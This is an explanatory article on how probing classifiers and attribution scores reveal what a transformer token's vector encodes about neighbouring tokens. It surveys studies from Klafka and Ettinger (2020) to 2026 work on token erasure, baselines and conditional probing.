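# What probes and attribution scores show about information that one token's vector carries about other tokens

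## What does it mean for one token's vector to carry information about another token?

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. At first, this vector depends only on the token and its position in the text. In each layer, a mechanism called attention then adds numbers computed from the vectors at other positions. As a result, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers differs from the one in a sentence about loans. The vector at a token position after a given layer is called a contextual vector, and also a "hidden state", "activation" or "representation".

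Attention mixes material across positions, so one token's vector may contain information about other tokens. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, ask whether the vector at "questioned" in "The lawyer questioned the judge" reflects properties of "lawyer" or of "judge". Researchers have two main tools for such questions. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to read a property off a vector, and an attribution score is a number for how much one input token contributed to a vector or to an output. Researchers tend to report results from both by saying that one token's vector carries information about another token, but that phrase covers several different claims.

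### One layer, step by step

We treat each of the five words as one token. The model first looks up each token in a table of learned vectors, the embedding table. In the smaller version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, each vector has 768 numbers. BERT then adds a second learned vector for the token's position (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), so the same word starts with different numbers in first and fourth place. At this point, the vector at "questioned" depends only on that word and on its being the third token.

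Attention comes next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in a form that makes the contributions of single tokens easy to follow. A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for each position. To update "questioned", the head takes the query at that position and multiplies it with the key at each position it has access to. The result is one score per position. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

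$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head output at } i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $i$ is the position being updated, $j$ ranges over the positions it draws from, $d_k$ is the dimension of a key, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix that maps the result back to the full width of the vector. Queries and keys determine how much each position contributes, while values determine what it contributes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that these two operations are separable, and describes a head's basic action as moving information from one token's position to another's.

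The model then adds the head outputs to the existing vector through the residual connection, so attention never overwrites the old vector outright. For example, suppose that vectors have only two entries and that the vector at "questioned" is (2, −1). A single head gives weight 0.7 to "lawyer", 0.2 to "questioned" itself and 0.1 to "The", and their values after the output matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The weighted sum is (0.7, 0.2), so the updated vector is (2.7, −0.8). If "lawyers" replaces "lawyer" and has the value (−1, 0) with the same weight, the updated vector is (1.3, −0.8). The first entry at "questioned" therefore depends on whether one lawyer or several did the questioning, although the word "questioned" has not changed.

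Last comes the feed-forward step. The model passes each position's vector through a small two-stage network and adds the output back in, again by a residual connection. This step works on one position at a time, so it brings in nothing new from elsewhere. It can, however, recombine what attention has already brought in. (Real models also rescale the vectors before each step, which makes no difference to the outline.)

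The next layer repeats these steps with the updated vectors, which makes it harder to trace where information came from. After one layer, the vector at "lawyer" contains some information from "The". When a head in the second layer moves information from "lawyer" to "questioned", some of it originally came from "The". After dozens of layers, a vector is a sum of contributions that reached it by a very large number of routes. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these later vectors "embeddings" because they believe that models often reserve parts of the vector for information about other tokens. They also found that the original token embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions in wide models, which leaves room for other information, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Their detailed analysis covered only toy models with at most two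 layers and no feed-forward steps, so for large models the claim about reserved parts is more a reasonable expectation than a measurement.

### Which way the material can move

In a decoder-only model, the design behind GPT and most of today's chat systems, only the position itself and the ones before it contribute to the sum over $j$ in the formula. Developers train such a model to predict each next token, so they add a causal mask to the attention scores to prevent it from using the tokens it is supposed to predict. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) writes the mask as a square matrix with zeros on and below the diagonal and minus infinity above it. Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. Because the mask applies in every layer, information from later tokens can't arrive indirectly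 either. The vector at "questioned" can take in information from "The" and "lawyer" but nothing from "judge".

*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) applies this to pairs of sentences with the same opening. The vectors for "She loves summer" are "identical by construction" in "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings", however much the endings differ in meaning.

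BERT removes this restriction, so its vector at "questioned" draws on all five words. Devlin and colleagues made their smaller model the same size as the GPT of the time to compare the two, and the architectures are nearly identical apart from the attention masking. BERT needed a different kind of training because, with attention in both directions, a word could indirectly "see itself" through its neighbours, which would make ordinary next-word prediction trivial. The team instead selected 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the context on both sides. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged.

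The causal rule applies to positions rather than words, so if "judge" also occurs earlier in the prompt, a later "questioned" can draw on that earlier occurrence. Springer and colleagues use this by feeding the model the same text twice and taking vectors from the second copy, where even the opening words can draw on the whole first copy. In a test with Mistral-7B, they averaged the second-copy vectors over only the shared opening of two sentences. The average was usually closer to the query sentence when the ending paraphrased the query's ending than when it meant something else, which shows that information about the ending had reached the opening. Kukić and colleagues repeated the input several times and fine-tuned recent decoder-only models to label individual words. Across four datasets, Mistral-7B reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 83.8 with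 four repetitions and 83.3 with the causal mask removed altogether, a difference well within the error margins. Anyone who measures cross-token information in a decoder-only model therefore has to check the whole prompt for earlier copies of the word in question, especially in a long chat where a user may have pasted the same passage twice.

### Probes and attribution scores

Every measurement of this kind involves a probed token, whose vector the researcher examines, and a queried token, which the researcher wants to learn something about. Klafka and Ettinger call the queried token the "target word", while other researchers use "target" for the probed token.

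Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines a probe as a function that takes a vector and returns a probability for each possible label of a property. The researcher trains the probe on vectors with known labels, without changing the language model, and then tests it on held-out vectors. The probe is successful if its average error on those vectors falls below some threshold. In the lawyer sentence, the probed token is the verb, the queried token is the subject noun, and the property is grammatical number. To train a probe for this property, a researcher can generate thousands of sentences of the same shape, some with singular subjects and some with plural ones, run each through the model, keep only the vector at the verb, and train a classifier to label it "singular" or "plural". Klafka and Ettinger did this with 4,000 training sentences and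 1,000 test sentences per task, using a network with one hidden layer as the classifier. In the invented two-number model above, a probe would need only the rule "singular if the first entry is above 2".

The verbs in that task are all in the past tense because a form like "questioned" is the same for singular and plural subjects, whereas "questions" and "question" reveal the subject's number. As a check, Klafka and Ettinger trained the same classifiers on GloVe vectors, an older type that assigns each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. These classifiers did no better than chance at every position except that of the queried word. Whatever a probe finds at the verb in this design must therefore have come from the context. In natural text, the probed token's identity may already predict the property, so the researcher needs a baseline that measures how well identity alone predicts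 it. A property is decodable, then, when a stated class of probe predicts it on held-out data better than a stated baseline.

Attribution scores need no labels or training. In the invented example, the updated vector at "questioned" was a sum, and one piece of it, (0.7, 0), came from "lawyer". The rest, (2, −0.8), came from the position of "questioned" itself and combines the old vector with that position's own share of the attention output. The two pieces have lengths of 0.7 and about 2.15, so scoring by length gives "lawyer" roughly a quarter of the total. If we leave out the old vector and count only what passed through attention, the score of "lawyer" rises to 78%. Both scores are valid, because an attribution score depends on the method used, including what the method counts.

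Ferrando and colleagues describe several approaches, including measuring the pieces that attention mixes together. Other researchers delete an input token and measure how much the probability of the model's prediction changes, or compute how sensitive the prediction is to tiny changes in each token's embedding. These two methods usually give scores for an output, such as the probability of "judge" as the next word after "The lawyer questioned the", whereas the mixing scores can also apply to a vector in the middle of the model. None of these scores shows which property of "lawyer" made the difference. A probe's result identifies a property, but doesn't show which token the model got it from or by what route.

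### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who writes that the vector at "questioned" carries information about another word in the sentence may mean any of the following.

- Association: across some body of text, the vector and the queried token vary together, so that knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other.
- Decodability: a stated class of probe can pick up that association and predict the queried token, or some property of it, in sentences it has not met before.
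- Dependence: if someone replaced the queried token and left the rest of the input alone, the vector would change.
- Use: the model's later computation relies on the information, so that its output would change if someone removed the information from the vector.

A claim on the list can hold even when an earlier one fails. Take a decoder-only model, with "questioned" as the probed token and "judge", which comes later in the sentence, as the queried token. Dependence fails because the causal mask keeps the vector at "questioned" the same if "judge" is replaced with "witness". But in ordinary English prose, the object of "questioned" is much more often a person than an inanimate thing, while the object of "opened" is more often a thing, such as a door. Over a large collection of real sentences, the vector at the verb will therefore vary with the object that follows, and a probe trained on that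 collection should predict whether the object is a living thing much better than chance. Association and decodability both hold, even though the model passes no information from "judge" to "questioned".

Elhage and colleagues discuss the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's vector. This model can't move information between positions, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Because "Obama" often follows "Barack", the vector at "Barack" is strongly associated with the token to its right, even though the model has not taken in any information from that token.

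Klafka and Ettinger chose the nouns and verbs in their experiment so that one word gave no useful hint about the tested property of another, even where this led to odd sentences such as "The car betrayed the judge". Probes on GPT's vectors performed at chance at every position to the left of the queried word, because without the regularities of ordinary English there was no association for them to find. Association, and decodability with it, therefore depends on the collection of sentences as well as the vector, so probe results for the same model can differ between collections.

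Dependence is also weak evidence by itself, because nearly every token has some effect on the vectors of the tokens that can attend to it. Softmax weights are never exactly zero except where the mask makes them so. Replacing "lawyer" with "attorney" will therefore nearly always shift the vector at "questioned", though perhaps only in the fifth decimal place. It is more informative to test whether the vector changes in a consistent way when singular becomes plural, across many different nouns, and a probe can help with this. The evidence is strongest when a probe decodes the property and replacing the queried token moves both the vector and the probe's output in the expected direction.

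None of this shows whether the model uses the information. Suppose that a probe can tell whether "lawyer" is singular or plural from the vector at "questioned" in the last layer of a decoder-only model. After that layer, the model only converts the vector into probabilities for the next word, which hardly depends on how many lawyers there were. The information could be left over from earlier layers and have no effect on the output. To find out, researchers have to alter the vector and see whether the output changes, and such tests have their own difficulties.

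### Information, use and misrepresentation

Machine learning researchers commonly call any internal vector a "representation", but philosophers of cognitive science use the term more strictly. For them, a state represents a property only if its representing that property helps explain what the system does. Harding proposes three criteria for testing whether a language model represents a property in this stricter sense. The model's vectors must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for a vector to get the property wrong.

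Harding's information criterion requires a successful probe, a requirement justified by information theory. Write $Z$ for the property and $h$ for the vector. The mutual information between them, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, is the uncertainty about the property minus the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be smaller than the remaining uncertainty $H(Z \mid h)$. The mutual information is therefore at least $H(Z)$ minus the probe's expected error. A high error doesn't show that the mutual information is low, because a better probe might exist.

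Harding cautions that, strictly speaking, a single vector carries no information. The 768 numbers at "questioned" in one sentence are informative only relative to the pattern of such vectors across many sentences and some way of decoding that pattern. A claim such as "this vector carries the subject's grammatical number" is therefore shorthand for a claim about a population of vectors and a decoder.

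The tests for the other two criteria require interventions on the vector. To test for use, the researcher reduces the information about the property, tries to leave everything else in the vector unchanged, and checks whether the model's performance gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher shifts the vector towards the correct value and checks whether performance improves. Harding's example is a BERT model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting the vector towards "noun" makes the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that supports the explanation, but if the shift has no effect, the error has another cause. This criterion is useful in probing work because a probe can give a wrong answer either because it decoded the vector incorrectly or because the model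 misrepresented the word, and only the second helps to explain the model's mistakes.

Harding's information criterion covers association and decodability, and the use criterion matches the claim of the same name. None of the three criteria corresponds to dependence. In Harding's framework, the property may belong to a single word or to a whole sentence, but the criteria don't require the information to have come from any particular token in either case. For claims about two particular tokens, where the information came from matters a great deal. A decoder-only model's vector at "questioned" could carry information about the coming object, and the model could use that information to predict the next words. The vector could also misrepresent the object if the sentence ends in "the evidence". It would then meet all three criteria for a property of a word that had no effect on it.

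## What have probes found in one token's vector about the words around it?

In 2019 and 2020, researchers made the first detailed studies of what one token's vector carries about the words around it, using models that are small by today's standards. The most systematic study is by Klafka and Ettinger, who tested what the vector of each word in a five-word sentence reveals about the subject, verb and object. Other researchers have traced such information from layer to layer, and since 2024 they have also looked for it in decoder-only models closer to those in use now.

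### A map of a five-word sentence

The test of subject number at "questioned" is one of a set that Klafka and Ettinger ran. They generated a separate collection of sentences for each question and trained a separate classifier for each position. The tests covered three properties of nouns, which were number, gender ("waiter" or "waitress") and animacy ("car" or "turtle"). They also covered three properties of verbs, which were tense, whether the verb describes a change in the object or a state, and whether it can also be used without an object, as "melted" is in "the ice melted". Each property has two values in equal proportions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

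The vectors came from the final layers of BERT, the original GPT, and ELMo, all released in 2018. ELMo runs recurrent networks over the text in both directions instead of using attention. Klafka and Ettinger repeated the training 50 times for each combination and left out the occasional run that failed to learn. Smaller and larger classifiers gave similar results, and the second-to-last layer showed the same overall pattern as the last.

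In BERT and ELMo, the classifiers recovered the subject's number well from all five words, often almost perfectly, though somewhat less well from the object noun. In GPT, they recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from every word after the subject.

The classifiers recovered the subject's gender almost perfectly from BERT's vector for the subject, but only about 75% of the time from its vector for any other word. ELMo's vectors carried the subject's gender strongly from the verb onwards, so BERT's gap may not be due to English verbs agreeing with their subjects in number but not in gender. Information about verbs was weaker overall and more evenly spread across the sentence. Of the verb properties, all three models did best on whether the verb can also be used without an object.

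In GPT, probes predicted the subject's animacy more accurately from the vectors at the verb and later words than from the vector at the subject itself. From the vector at the object noun, they recovered more about the subject than about the object. The later words could still have got this information from the subject, because attention in each layer uses the vectors from the layer below. The verb can get animacy from an early layer's vector at "lawyer", and GPT's remaining layers can then turn the vector at "lawyer" into a prediction of the next word. By the final layer, that vector may contain little about "lawyer" that a probe can detect.

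In a sentence this short, the words are all close together, so Klafka and Ettinger also tested longer ones, such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The patterns hardly changed for BERT and GPT. In ELMo, the object noun's vector carried much less information about whether the subject was singular or plural than it had in the short sentences, perhaps because a recurrent network passes information along one word at a time, whereas attention connects distant positions directly.

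### The property or the word itself

For each task, Klafka and Ettinger used 100 queried words across 5,000 sentences, so a noun such as "lawyers" occurs about 50 times, roughly 40 of them in the training set. They balanced the two labels across the training and test sets but don't mention using different queried words in each. Nearly every queried word in the test sentences must therefore also have occurred in training.

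This means a classifier at the verb could score well without finding any general signal for "plural". If the verb's vector carries information about which noun was the subject, the classifier could learn to recognize 100 nouns and memorize the label for each. The check with static GloVe vectors doesn't exclude this, because it only rules out clues in the other words. Researchers could check for memorization by training the classifier on some nouns and testing it on others.

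The gender result is evidence that memorization doesn't explain everything. The gender task had as many queried words and sentences as the number task, so a classifier that relied only on recognizing the subject should do about equally well on both, but classifiers using BERT's vectors did far better on number. BERT probably carries number in some general form, while part of the 75% for gender may come from recognizing individual nouns. In either case the information came from the subject, so context supplied it even though the repeated words make it unclear what the classifiers learned.

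Klafka and Ettinger also tested whether a classifier could pick the queried noun from 30 candidates, where guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Its accuracy was far above that for all three models, but well below 100%. BERT's vectors carried the subject's identity about equally well at every position, and GPT's did so from the subject onwards. ELMo's results dropped sharply at the determiners and the object noun. Klafka and Ettinger concluded that the models encode general features of neighbouring words more strongly than their identities.

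The accuracies don't quite support that conclusion, because the tasks differ in size. A property with two equally common values carries one bit of information, while a choice among 30 equally common words carries about 4.9 bits. A classifier that names the right noun half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 29 has extracted about 1.5 bits, more than the one bit that a perfect classifier for number can extract. The experiment shows that exact identity is harder to recover without error, but a vector could still contain more information about identity than about number.

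### From layer to layer

How well a probe can name neighbouring words also depends on the layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained classifiers on every layer of BERT to name the words up to three places before or after the probed word. They used ordinary English text, with 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible answers. At the input, before any attention, the classifiers named neighbouring words correctly 6% to 12% of the time. Accuracy peaked at 62.3% for the next word in layer 3 and at 51.2% for the previous word in layer 2, then fell in the higher layers. Other researchers had already found an attention head in layer 3 of BERT that mostly attends to the next token, which fits the next-word peak there.

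| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, best layer with context | ELMo, before any context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probed word itself | 84.8% | 81.5% | 85.0% |
| Next word | 62.3% | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| Two places away | 24.2% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Three places away | 14.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

A score of 62.3% among more than 8,000 words suggests that BERT's vectors encode more than general information about neighbouring words. Klafka and Ettinger probably got a weaker result for word identity partly because they used the last layers, where BERT's information about neighbouring words has faded. Kunz and Kuhlmann were also sceptical about probing in general. If a vector contains the identities of nearby words, a classifier that seems to find grammatical structure in the vector may be inferring that structure from the words.

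A trained classifier can also pick up signals that the model itself wouldn't use to predict a word. In *Reconstruction Probing*, Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023) therefore used the model's own predictions. They ran a sentence such as "Buddy chased the cat" through BERT and saved the vectors at "Buddy" from every layer. They then ran the sentence again with every other word blanked out and the saved vectors put back at "Buddy", so those vectors were BERT's only source of information about the missing words. Across 10,000 sentences, BERT's top ten predictions included the missing word only 22.1% of the time. For RoBERTa and DistilBERT, two related models, the figure was about 8%.

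These averages include words far from the probed one, so they aren't directly comparable with the 62.3% for the next word. The saved vectors helped most with nearby words and grammatically related ones. But much of that help came from the probed word and its position alone.

The rise and fall across layers depends on what a model learns to predict. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer transformers with the same architecture and source text but different objectives. One predicted the next word, one filled in masked words as BERT does, and one translated. To measure how much information vectors carried about neighbouring words, they collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words. For each occurrence, they found the most similar vectors in the same layer and counted how many came from occurrences with the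 same word immediately to the left or right.

In the masked-word model, this agreement rose up to the second layer and then fell, much as Kunz and Kuhlmann later found in BERT. Information about the word's own identity declined in the lower layers and returned in the top two, where the model has to predict the word at that position. In the next-word model, agreement on the previous word fell from layer to layer while agreement on the following word rose. The causal mask blocks information from the following word, so the rise must reflect the model's growing ability to predict it. These results support the explanation of GPT's weak information about its own nouns, since the top layers of a next-word model need little information about the word just processed.

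Comparing vectors by similarity can miss information that a probe could read, though. The distance between two vectors depends mostly on their largest differences, so information that occupies a small part of each vector hardly affects which ones are closest. Voita and colleagues measured how strongly a neighbour's identity affects the vector as a whole, and that influence can decline while the information remains available.

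Probes have since confirmed the pattern in a larger decoder-only model, Llama-2-7b. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on each of the model's 32 layers. On ordinary text, probes on later layers were gradually worse at identifying the current and previous tokens and better at predicting the next one.

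Linear probes in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a vector's own token very well in the earliest layers and less well after that. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. This differs from Voita and colleagues' earlier results, in which information about the token's identity declined steadily in the next-word model and recovered at the very top of the masked-word model. The 2026 study also suggests that a word's surface form may continue to affect the vector after a linear probe has become worse at identifying the word.

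### Names and words made of several tokens

The decline is gradual on ordinary text overall but much more sudden in particular places. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much alone. Names such as "Star Wars" also take several tokens. Earlier work had found that models gather facts about a name at its last token, so Feucht and colleagues asked whether the vector at "Wars" also contains "Star".

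Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text, with a separate probe for each layer and each distance, from three tokens back to one ahead. They then tested the probes on the last tokens of names in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had completed correctly. In the early layers, accuracy fell steeply for both the preceding tokens and the last token itself. The same drops appeared at the ends of more than 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and in Llama-3-8b. The researchers call this "erasure" and interpret it as a trace of a process that joins the tokens into a single unit of meaning.

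Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the drop occurred because the probes were trained on too few names. The first and middle tokens of the same names showed no comparable drop, and token sequences from names were about as common in the probes' training data as other sequences. For single-token names, where there is nothing to join, the probes predicted the previous token almost perfectly.

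Feucht and colleagues then used the drop to search for such units. For a token at position $t$ and another token $i$ places away, they calculated

$$\delta(t,i) = P_1(t+i) - P_9(t+i),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_9$ are the probabilities that the probes for layers 1 and 9 give to the correct token. A large value means that the token became much harder to read between those layers. To score a sequence such as "Cal", "g", "ary", they took the drops for the two tokens before each position and the last token's drop for itself. They added the drops for tokens inside the sequence, subtracted those for tokens outside it, and divided by the number of terms. The shorter sequence "g", "ary" loses points because "Cal", which also becomes hard to read, lies outside it.

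The search worked only moderately well. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, and 44.9% were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. Only 5% of the roughly 900 sequences it found for Llama-3-8b were words or names, although others were recognizable phrases such as "gold medalists". Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, so fewer words need joining. Even so, a sharp drop in readability is an unreliable sign that a model treats a sequence as one word.

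The term "erasure" is also stronger than the evidence. A linear probe trained on general text learns how a vector usually encodes the previous token. If the model replaces separate codes for "Star" and "Wars" with one code for the film series, the probe will fail even though the new code still implies that "Star" came first. Researchers have since proved that different prompts almost always produce different vectors in a decoder-only model, so the earlier tokens are unlikely to literally disappear.

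*From Tokens to Words* (2024) provides direct evidence for such a new code. Researchers tried to retrieve whole words from the vectors of words that they or the tokenizer had split. In Llama-2, Llama-3, Yi and Mistral models, the success rate rose over the first several layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. The pieces become harder to read while the success rate is rising.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) adds evidence from interventions that this joining happens mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. The researchers also trained a probe at the last piece of each split word to predict whether the joining would succeed. The probe worked for isolated words and for words in context, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the labels. The test compared only the most and least successful fifths of the words, which made it easier than testing all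 the words.

But information about a name doesn't always collect at its last token. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes to classify the names of drug groups in Llama-based models. Probes on the sum of all the vectors in a name were almost perfect, while probes on single tokens did much worse. The researchers concluded that the model spreads the meaning across several positions. That may be right, but the sum also carries a trace of every token in the name, and those tokens might be enough to identify the group without the model's processing. A comparison with a probe on the sum of the input embeddings would separate these explanations.

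### Where in a sentence the information collects

In Klafka and Ettinger's identity test, GPT's vector at the second "the" gave the best result for the subject noun, better than the subject's own vector. One possible reason is that "the" has little meaning of its own, which leaves more of its vector free for context. Kim and colleagues tested this idea on pairs such as an auxiliary and its verb, expecting the function word's vector to carry more information about the content word than the reverse. This held for every type of pair in BERT, but RoBERTa showed no consistent difference and DistilBERT mostly showed the opposite, so free space in the vector can't be the whole explanation.

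Decoder-only models nevertheless give similar results. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) used a small trained network to combine one token's vectors from all layers, then used the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. Across OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. Part of a good reconstruction may be guesswork, because a language model can fill in likely words without getting them from the vectors.

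The closest recent counterpart to the 30-way identity test is in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object of simple sentences with high accuracy from a large language model's last-layer vector at the full stop. This suggests that a final layer can hold the identities of several earlier words in a form that a linear probe can read, which is more than Klafka and Ettinger found in 2020. However, the two experiments used different sentences and candidate words, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the five-word design on current decoder-only models. It is still unknown whether such models also encode the subject better than the object, as GPT did.

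The vector at one position may be able to hold only a limited amount of information about earlier tokens. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of the vectors at one position, a measure of how much they vary across inputs. In Llama 3.2-1B, the entropy grew with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it levelled off at a higher value and after more text. The researchers interpret this as a fixed capacity in each layer, beyond which the model discards or distorts information about earlier tokens. Entropy doesn't show which tokens the model loses information about, and the plateau could also reflect a limit of the estimation method.

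A token can also help a model copy a name without storing the name. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending* (2026) studied prompts in which a model has to repeat a name from earlier in the text. The researchers stopped the other context words from attending to the name but still let the final position attend to it. With two of the five prompt templates, the model often failed to copy the name exactly, for example giving "George" for "Orwell". The final position also attended much less to the name. Restoring the context's attention to the name in layers 5 and 6 alone improved copying substantially. Yet the vectors of the context words generally didn't contain the name. The information these words took from the name seems to have helped the final position find it and copy it from its original position, so a probe for the name's identity at those words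 would have missed their contribution.

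## How much of a probe's success comes from the probed token itself?

In English text, the word "Francisco" usually follows "San". A probe on the vector at "Francisco" can therefore predict the previous word most of the time, even if attention has moved no information there from "San". Klafka and Ettinger designed their sentences to exclude such clues, and their check with GloVe vectors confirmed that they had. But many researchers probe natural text or looser templates, where the probed token, its position or some other word may reveal the answer. They need to measure how much of the probe's accuracy these clues can explain.

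### Routes to a correct answer

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the vectors at "Diego" and other words in news articles to predict the word before each one. For one occurrence of "Diego", the probe correctly predicts "San". Any of the following could be the reason.

- The probed token is correlated with the queried token. "Diego" often follows "San", so the identity of "Diego" is enough for a good guess.
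- Attention copied material from the queried token. The vector at "Diego" contains something that came from "San", and the probe picks it up. This is what people usually have in mind when they say that one token's vector carries information about another.
- A third token predicts the answer. If "California" occurs earlier in the article, "Diego" is more likely to be part of the city's name than a man's first name. Attention may have brought in material from "California" and nothing from "San".
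- The position or the template gives the answer away. Many news articles open with the name of a city, so "Diego" as the second word of an article nearly always follows "San".
- The probe memorized words. Suppose that the question is whether the previous word is Spanish. The probe may have learned from its training data that "San" counts as Spanish, and "Los" too, without finding any general signal for Spanish words in the vector.

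Several of these can be true of the same vector. Only the copying route uses information from the queried token itself. Memorization can build on copying, though, because the probe may identify a copied word and output the label it memorized for that word. The third-token route does show that the vector contains context, but that context comes from a different word than the researcher thinks.

### Dividing the information

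Information theory gives an exact way to separate the probed token's share from the rest. Write $T$ for the identity of the probed token, $Q$ for the queried token or the property of interest, and $h$ for the vector. We can calculate how much $h$ and $T$ together reveal about $Q$ in two ways, depending on which one we count first:

$$I(h,T;Q) = I(T;Q) + I(h;Q \mid T) = I(h;Q) + I(T;Q \mid h).$$

The term $I(h;Q \mid T)$ is what the vector adds for someone who already knows the probed token. The last term, $I(T;Q \mid h)$, is what the token's identity adds for someone who already has the vector. If the vector determines its own token, the identity adds nothing and this last term is zero. That leaves

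$$I(h;Q) = I(T;Q) + I(h;Q \mid T).$$

The vector's total information about the queried token is then the information its own token gives plus what only context can supply.

For a worked example, suppose that $T$ and $Q$ each have two equally common values and that they agree 90% of the time. Before we know anything, the uncertainty about $Q$ is one bit. Once we know $T$, the remaining uncertainty is

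$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

so the own token supplies about 0.531 bits. Now suppose that a probe on the vector is right 95% of the time and makes errors equally often for both values. The same formula with 0.95 and 0.05 gives a remaining uncertainty of 0.286 bits, so the probe's answers carry 0.714 bits about $Q$. The probe calculates its answers from the vector alone, and no calculation can add information about $Q$ that the vector lacks. The vector must therefore carry at least 0.714 bits, and at least 0.714 − 0.531 = 0.183 bits of that come from context.

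The improvement from 90% to 95% accuracy means that context supplied at least 39% of the 0.469 bits that the probed token left undetermined. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much information the probed token itself supplies. If the two tokens agreed only half the time, the probed token would supply none, and the same 95% would be evidence of 0.714 bits from context.

The result is a lower bound, so a weak probe proves little about whether context contributes information. A probe with 85% accuracy shows only 0.390 bits, less than the probed token supplies by itself. Such a probe would have missed information that is certainly in the vector, because always answering with the value that matches the probed token is right 90% of the time.

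The split also credits the probed token with any information that the context repeats. In a collection where "Francisco" always follows "San", "Francisco" alone identifies the previous word, so the context term is zero even if attention copied "San" perfectly. Testing whether attention copies the previous word requires sentences in which other words come before "Francisco". A large context term is also ambiguous, because it covers position and other context tokens as well as the queried token.

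### Baselines without context

The simplest control is to train the same kind of probe on an input that identifies the probed token but contains nothing from its context. This input can be a static embedding such as GloVe or the model's own layer-0 vector for the token, before any attention. If the probe does as well on this input as on the contextual vector, the token's identity can explain its success.

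Kunz and Kuhlmann's 2020 experiment on naming neighbouring words included a layer-0 baseline. It scored far above chance, so word pairs such as "San Francisco" help. But about 50 percentage points of BERT's best result for the next word remain unexplained by such pairs.

The two baselines rule out slightly different explanations for a probe's success. GloVe vectors are trained separately from the model, and a probe may do worse on them only because they encode a word's properties in a form that is harder for the probe to use. Layer 0 avoids this problem because it uses the model's own embeddings. In BERT, layer 0 also includes the vector for the token's position, so this baseline controls for both position and identity. Llama and many other recent models add no position vector at the input and instead introduce position through attention, so a layer-0 baseline doesn't control for position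 in these models.

A table of each token's most frequent answer is an even simpler baseline, and it can also be used to split the test data. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, did this for parts of speech, which can vary for the same word ("judge" can be a noun or a verb). They tested their probes separately on words with their most common tag and words with any other tag. Knowing the word is enough to tag the first group correctly but leads to the wrong tag for the second, where a probe needs the context. As one would expect, accuracy at layer 0 was much higher for the common tags.

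### Conditional probing

Subtracting the accuracy at layer 0 from the accuracy at a later layer can hide information that a vector gained from context. The earlier studies of BERT and Llama-2 found that a token's own identity becomes harder to read in some layers, so a vector may gain information from context while a probe loses access to some of what it could read at layer 0. Suppose that a probe is right 90% of the time at layer 0 and 88% of the time at layer 10. Context may have added information despite the difference of −2 points, because the probe at layer 10 may be right in exactly the cases where the token's own identity is misleading.

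Hewitt and colleagues proposed a solution in 2021, which they call conditional probing. The researcher joins the two vectors end to end and trains a probe on the result. If this probe is right 95% of the time in the invented example, the later layer has added 5 points to what layer 0 provides. Kunz and Kuhlmann write the simple difference and the conditional version as

$$\text{baselined gain}_i = \mathrm{Acc}(h_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_0), \qquad \text{conditional gain}_i = \mathrm{Acc}([h_i;h_0]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_0),$$

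where $h_i$ is the vector after layer $i$ and the square brackets stand for joining.

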